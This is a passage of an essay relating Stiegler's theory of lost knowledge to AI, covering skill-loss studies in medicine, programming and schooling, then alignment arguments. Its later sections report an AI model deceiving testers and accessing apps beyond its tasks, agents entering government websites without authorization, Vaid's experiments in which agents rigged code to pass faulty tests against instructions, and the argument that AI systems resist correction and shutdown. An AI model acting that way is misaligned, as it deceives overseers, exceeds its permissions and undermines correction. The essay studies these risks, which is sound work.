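Most of this research concerns learners, but Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who were already skilled at spotting adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it afterwards. This is the case closest to what Stiegler meant by proletarianization, but the study's design is weak. As *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out, a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes over the same period. The patients might have been different, for example.

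*Epistemic Transfer* also summarizes a randomized experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which programmers learned an unfamiliar library, a package of ready-made code. Those with access to AI learned it less well, and how well they learned it seemed to depend on how they used the AI.

Other researchers have found no harm. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomized experiment in which participants had to find the root cause of a problem, some with AI, and then answer questions about the case without it. Those who had used AI did no worse, and the less educated among them did modestly better. Karny and colleagues (2024) detected no later loss of skill, but no lasting gain either.

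The difference may be due to the tests. The questions about the root cause were about the case the AI had just helped with, so people could repeat what they had learned from it, whereas Liu and colleagues gave people new problems. Remembering an explanation is easier than producing one, and Stiegler's theory is about the ability to produce one.

### The same model with guardrails

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of using AI in high-school mathematics, in a trial with roughly 1,000 students. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* reports that students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better than the control group in practice but 17% worse in the exam, which they took without it. Other students used an AI tutor with safeguards designed to support their learning, which removed most of the harm.

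That result is good evidence for Stiegler's claim that a technology is not simply remedy or poison, and judging "AI in schools" as a whole would have missed the difference. But the improvement came from the designers changing the tool, not from students learning to take better care of themselves. This supports the objection of Stiegler's interviewers that some of the danger lies in the tool itself. Alombert accepts this more readily than Stiegler did, and insists that the pharmakon depends on technical functions and not only on use. The change also removed most of the harm without amounting to a remedy, which would leave students better at mathematics on their own than if they had never had the tutor.

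It is less clear that asking for hints protects users. In the second fractions trial, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But people who had the AI and didn't use it solved 89%. That was 12 points better than the control group, whose situation was almost the same, which suggests that they were more able or more determined to begin with. The people who asked for hints may have differed in the same way.

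*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, has a similar problem. People who had requested AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. But participants chose whether to ask for help, so the help may not have caused the difference.

Liu and colleagues doubt that AI tools with safeguards will be enough. They call such measures "band-aids" because the temptation to hand work over to AI remains. A student using an AI tutor with safeguards can still open an ordinary chatbot in another window.

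### What the trials leave out

Liu and colleagues' trials lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately afterwards. Stiegler thought that adopting a technology takes time, so the trials may have tested people before they had learned to use AI well. But practice with AI may not be enough to teach them. *Epistemic Transfer* describes a study over several weeks in which people's accuracy before they received help did not detectably improve, and their accuracy on new items just after using AI declined.

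The studies also test narrow skills. Solving fractions and detecting adenomas are easy to score, but none of the studies measured care, such as whether people learned when to stop using the AI. They also didn't measure what a society knows as a whole. If every doctor becomes slightly worse at reading a scan, patients may be safe as long as a few specialists can still catch the machine's mistakes. But if those specialists retire without successors, the loss is much greater than any individual's test score would show.

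Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, explains how people might lose knowledge by using AI, without drawing on Stiegler. He distinguishes understanding why something is true from learning it from a reliable source. He argues that societies need both, but language models offer only answers, and the more reliable these are, the less reason people have to seek understanding. If enough people stop seeking it, few will be able to justify what everyone believes. Hila does not measure whether this is happening, but if his argument is right, making AI more accurate will not solve the problem and may make it worse.

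### Writing, calculators and washing machines

People have had similar fears about earlier technologies. *Automation and Loss of Knowledge* (Kangaskoski, 2023) describes a lecture in Helsinki where an AI consultant told the audience that the conductor Sergiu Celibidache thought people should listen only to music played in the same room. "How silly that sounds today," the consultant said. Plato's fear of writing and the fear that calculators would ruin arithmetic can sound just as silly.

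Kangaskoski replies that nobody has a definite way of knowing whether memory or musical listening got better or worse, and that one invention being harmless doesn't prove the next will be. But the first point also means that nobody can be sure there was a serious loss. The second is right, but it only leaves open the possibility that AI is harmful.

He takes that argument from Stiegler, who holds that people always lose some knowledge when a machine takes over a task, and that they make up for the loss only if they use the time they save to gain new knowledge. Kangaskoski has a washing machine and knows little about stains, soaking times or water temperatures, but he is happy with this because he wants to spend the time on other skills. A student who has ChatGPT write her paper also saves time, but she skips the searching, thinking and composing that the paper was supposed to teach her.

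This is the best answer to the objection, and it explains why calculators mostly turned out well. They do the arithmetic and leave people to learn the harder skill of deciding what to calculate and what the result means. But the order of learning matters. Alombert says that people need to count on their fingers and multiply on paper before they use a calculator, and to form arguments with a pencil before they write prompts. In the same conversation, Henri Verdier adds that French naval officers begin their training on a sailing ship.

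A chatbot can do a student's arithmetic, choose the method and explain the result. It can also do much of whatever she might turn to next, so it is harder for her to find a use for the time she saves. She can still learn these things, but she will have to want the knowledge for its own sake, or someone will have to require her to learn it.

### Tools under collective control

Alombert blames the harm on near-monopolies that build AI systems for profit. She wants technologies that require people to contribute and judge, and she does not conclude that people should give up AI. Wikipedia is her main example, because its contributors debate and check one another's work under rules anyone can read. Pol.is helps large numbers of citizens find proposals on which opposing camps agree. On Tournesol, people rate videos for qualities such as clarity and reliability, and an algorithm recommends videos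 based on these ratings instead of popularity.

She favours small generative AI models that run locally, on controlled data, for tasks that people have decided together to automate. She helped to develop a tool that transcribes recorded videos so that researchers can search for a word and jump to where it is spoken. They still have to watch and interpret the videos themselves. With the economist Gaël Giraud, she has also proposed that the large AI companies pay into a democratically managed common fund to support new cultural work and collaborative platforms. She argues that these companies have taken their data from authors and volunteers without helping to renew what they use.

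The fund addresses unfairness better than it addresses the loss of skill. Changing who owns AI would not teach students to write, just as changing who owns a factory would not teach its workers a craft. Small models would not help either if they wrote students' essays just as well. Collective control protects knowledge only if the people in charge choose tools that leave some of the work to users, and they might prefer convenience, as customers do. Wikipedia and Tournesol show that such tools can exist, but neither can write an essay for a student facing a deadline.

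Alombert's suggestion for schools deals with that student more directly. Alombert and colleagues note that many French students already load their course notes into a model and have it coach them for exams. Alombert would encourage active uses like this by having teachers give more credit for individual interpretation and group work and less for standard exercises. She believes nobody can automate interpretation or group work. This is doubtful, since a chatbot will supply an unusual interpretation on request. But if the group has to defend its interpretation aloud, without the chatbot, the teacher can find out who has understood it.

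## Is the danger of AI lost knowledge or misaligned goals?

In most studies of skill loss, the AI did what people asked, and any harm appeared only after the AI was removed. Alignment researchers worry more about systems that do things nobody asked for. Stiegler came closest to discussing such systems in a lecture in Shanghai on 23 November 2018, but even there he said little about them.

### All thinking is artificial

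Stiegler (2018) postulated that "all noetic intelligence is artificial", meaning that thought in the full sense, including interpreting and deciding, depends on things people make. He dated such thought to the cave painters of some forty thousand years ago and traced it through writing, telescopes, calculating machines and recording media to AI. He was therefore unimpressed that machines can beat people, remarking that nobody would bother to make a bow and arrow or a car if it were no quicker than a human.

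Stiegler saw the danger as "artificial stupidity", his phrase for whatever speeds up disorder by destroying knowledge. Alombert later used the phrase as the title of her book. An animal's intelligence can fail, even fatally, but he thought that only an intelligence that relies on artefacts can be stupid. On his account, every technology has harmful side effects, and people correct them by thinking, usually with the help of further technologies. If a technology destroys the ability to think, people also lose the means of correcting its other harms.

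Stiegler took an image of the result from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who had feared a "fascist ant-state". Ants follow chemical trails without knowing where they lead. Stiegler thought that platforms connecting three and a half billion people could steer them similarly with "digital pheromones", the traces that users leave and software exploits. He thought people would become like ants only if they gave up their knowledge.

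Stiegler's discussion of machines that surpass people altogether relied on a 2017 essay by Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*. Kelly criticized the philosopher Nick Bostrom for drawing intelligence, in *Superintelligence* (2014), as a single line rising from small animals to geniuses. Kelly argued that there are many kinds of intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no human can do, and a calculator is exceptionally good at arithmetic. Stiegler agreed, but complained that Kelly had ignored how human intelligence moved outside the body, into tools and libraries.

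Kelly's point does little to remove the danger Bostrom had in mind. A system that was better than people at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers could do great harm even if it was worse than squirrels at finding acorns. Stiegler touched on the goals of such systems only in a footnote, where he quoted Kelly's proposal to build "friendly AIs" whose values match ours, then turned to how algorithms sort things into categories. He never argued that misaligned goals were a minor danger, so his side of the contrast has to be inferred from his general argument that the harm lies in what people lose.

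### Getting what you asked for

Alignment researchers start from the machine's behaviour. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) draws on Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell to set out these researchers' argument that AI could cause human extinction. The argument begins with the difficulty of saying exactly what we want. King Midas, for example, wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and his food did too.

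Almost any goal gives a system reasons to acquire resources, to stop people from changing the goal, and to keep running, because it can achieve nothing once someone has switched it off. The system may also learn to improve itself, with each improvement making the next one easier, until it is far more capable than people. When people notice that it is not doing what they meant and try to correct it, it resists, and by then it is too good at planning and persuasion for them to win.

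Explosive self-improvement is the most speculative of these steps, and the conclusion that people could not regain control depends heavily on it. But a system that resisted correction could do serious damage without becoming superintelligent.

Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. A common objection is that a very intelligent machine would know better. Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who doubts that a superintelligent system would fail to care that killing all humans is wrong. Bostrom's thesis still seems right, at least as a warning, because con artists often understand very well what their victims value and use that understanding to rob them.

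Stiegler's own lecture supports Bostrom here. He defines intelligence as "the accomplishment of a goal or an aim", and adds that the goal need not be a conscious representation. On that definition, a machine can pursue a goal without being conscious, and nothing guarantees that the goal is good. The lecture also includes a harmless case of the Midas problem. Software made at IRCAM, Stiegler's former institute, could produce the Queen of the Night's aria from *The Magic Flute* with only perfectly right notes, and the result was unbearable. Getting every note right had seemed to be what the musicians wanted, but that goal left out what made the aria worth hearing.

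### Agents that cheat

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the decision to safety concerns that researchers raised during internal testing. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. But it tried to deceive the company's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026).

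NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behaviour. A week earlier, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorization.

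It is unclear from these accounts how often the model misbehaved, but they suggest that greater capability had not made it behave better, and that the persistence that makes an agent useful can also make it overstep. However, OpenAI's staff noticed the problem and stopped the release, so people were still able to correct it.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 controlled experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid gave the agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a shared record listing a teammate's cheat as accepted.

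Some agents cheated without seeing a bad example. Of 68 lone agents that read a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that had an empty record and no such sentence. Cheating also spread when cheats were caught. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. Warnings from honest agents worked better, holding cheating to 12% after three rounds in networks of 256 agents, compared with 30% when the honest agents gave no warnings.

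Midas got exactly what he asked for, but these agents broke an explicit rule, so alignment takes more than careful wording of instructions. Vaid suggests that the agents took acceptance as permission and that they saw in the record a method that worked.

The experiments have limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5, a model made by Anthropic, never cheated, and reported the fault in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so capable systems do not have to fail this way. The agents that cheated took a forbidden shortcut, which is far less extreme than seizing power. The results support the early steps of the argument that AI threatens human extinction much better than the later ones.

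Even so, they expose a gap in Stiegler's theory, which doesn't account for a system that acts against its users. He described a pharmakon as a relationship, and looked for the damage in what people forget or never learn. But a programmer's agent can enter a system she told it to leave alone even if she has lost none of her skill. Stiegler could have replied, correctly, that care includes setting limits on a technology. However, if a model deceives the people who test its limits, better habits among its users will not be enough, and somebody has to change the model.

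### Is alignment a pseudo-problem?

In *The Metaphysics We Train*, Shakeri (2026) offers a way to avoid this conclusion. Drawing on Heidegger, he argues that AI systems lack *Sorge*, the concern of a mortal being for whom things are at stake, and so cannot question whether they should be optimizing their objective at all. (*Sorge* is usually translated as "Care", but Stiegler meant something different by care.) Shakeri concludes that engineers should treat AI as equipment, like a hammer, and stop trying to make it care about human values. He therefore considers the alignment problem a "pseudo-problem".

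In each of Shakeri's own examples, a system pursues an objective that does not match what people need from it, which is the problem alignment researchers are trying to solve. A medical triage program cuts costs by denying care to expensive patients. A policing program maximizes arrests, so it keeps sending officers to neighbourhoods that already have too many. A recommendation program promotes outrage because it brings clicks. Shakeri accepts that "misspecified objectives" is a true description of these failures, but he finds it incomplete.

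His remedy is to calibrate the instrument so that it reliably serves the person morally responsible for using it, which amounts to alignment. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) gives the usual description of alignment as ensuring that AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. This does not require a machine to have a conscience. A system can break its instructions whether or not anything is at stake for it, and unlike a hammer, it can take actions by itself, such as opening a government website.

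Shakeri is more convincing when he says that a person who will live with the consequences should make any irreversible decision. But that person offers little protection if she no longer knows enough to overrule the machine, and this is the danger that concerned Stiegler.

### Proofs without mathematicians

In 2026, mathematics lets us examine the danger of lost knowledge separately from that of misaligned goals. When a mathematician asks an AI system for a proof and gets a correct one, the system has done what she wanted. A program such as Lean can check every step, so she does not have to trust the system. If people still lose something, misalignment is not the cause.

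Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, write that the personal stakes are highest for early-career researchers. They surveyed graduate students and postdocs from almost 60 institutions in at least five countries, and ask senior mathematicians and university administrators to understand and act on this generation's concerns.

A postdoc who leaves for a job in a bank still knows her mathematics, so a threat to her career does not immediately destroy knowledge. The knowledge is at risk only later, if nobody takes her place. Correct proofs might then accumulate while fewer and fewer people can read them, which would fit Stiegler's definition of proletarianization.

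Stiegler believed that machines could not take over interpretation. In *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society*, he allowed that they can take over analysis and sometimes even certify new ideas by analytic means, as a proof checker might. But interpretation means choosing between possibilities that the existing records leave open, and such choices can produce new categories that transform a field. He wrote that this work "can never be delegated to systems".

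The Unique Games Conjecture is a hard test of that claim. It implies that, for many optimization problems, no fast method can even slightly beat the standard approximations, unless a large class of problems that experts believe to be hard turns out to be easy. OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture on 6 October, with a version for Lean. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026).

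A defender of Stiegler could reply that a construction is not yet a category. People posed the problem and set the rules of proof, and the construction will change mathematics only when mathematicians find other uses for it. This reply is partly right, since one proof does not reorganize a field. But Stiegler said that automated systems could never choose between the possibilities that existing records open up. As a prediction, this was wrong, because here a system found a path that specialists had missed for more than twenty years. If only the later human reception counts as interpretation, then machines cannot interpret by definition, and the claim no longer predicts anything about what they can do.

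A second proof counts, at least for now, against even a weaker form of the worry, in which machines can make the invention but people then fail to understand it. In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence used AI to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. Later that month, in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, Aaronson reported that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. People learned what a machine had discovered, so nobody was proletarianized.

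But those experts had trained for years before AI could do such work, and they had a good reason to study a famous result. People are less likely to study hundreds of lesser results as carefully. Delegating invention to AI may do little harm as long as enough people still learn to understand the results, and that task would fall to today's young mathematicians.

### Losing control without a rebellion

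Some alignment researchers have also worried about this loss. Stuart Russell called it enfeeblement in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book mostly about how to build machines that serve human preferences. He estimated that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning and teaching, because until now a civilization could survive only if each new generation learned how to run it. Once machines can run it for us, the practical reason to pass on that knowledge disappears. Russell thought the solution would probably have to be cultural rather than technical, and Stiegler would have agreed that no design can replace people's willingness to learn.

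Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to look after people, who also have less power to demand it. This could happen gradually, even if no AI system planned a takeover and each one did what its operator wanted.

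The argument resembles Stiegler's but describes a different loss. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned that people could lose their leverage while keeping all their knowledge, like skilled weavers whom nobody hires. Stiegler's proletarians no longer understand the systems they work with, though they may still be in charge of them, as the bankers of 2008 were. Each loss would probably hasten the other, because institutions that do not need educated workers have less reason to pay for education, and people who understand less are worse at defending their interests.

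*Gradual Disempowerment* also shows that aligning each system with its operator is not enough to protect everyone else. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that we must first align the economic system with human values, because companies that pursue endless growth will train AI to pursue it too. Stiegler similarly called in Shanghai for a new macro-economy that would value what increases knowledge and diversity. But putting economic reform first gives it too much weight, since a charity with no interest in growth could still deploy an agent that cheats on its tests. Economic reform is more relevant to Russell's problem, because somebody has to pay for learning that no employer needs.

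Stiegler's best objection to the alignment researchers is that a system can shape the intentions it is supposed to follow. LaCroix points out that the usual description of alignment does not say what or whose values should be the target. Suppose the target is each user's own values, and the system serves her perfectly. She asks it which job to take, how to vote and what to read, and after some years most of her opinions on these matters have come from its answers. The system still does what she wants, but she has had little practice in working out what that is, and her satisfaction is weak evidence that the system serves her well.

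Alignment researchers can reply that a good system would aim at what she would want after careful reflection, and would leave some of the thinking to her. This is a sensible goal, and the tutor with safeguards in the school mathematics trial suggests that designers can move towards it. But somebody must still check whether the system has understood what she would want on reflection. If she can no longer reflect without the system, she cannot check this herself and has to rely on its makers or on another machine.

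The same difficulty makes misalignment harder to detect. A competent programmer can usually spot the problem in code that merely returns the answer a faulty test expects, but a manager who never learned to program sees only that the tests passed. She could use an AI reviewer, and Vaid's reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but she couldn't tell for herself whether its verdicts were right.
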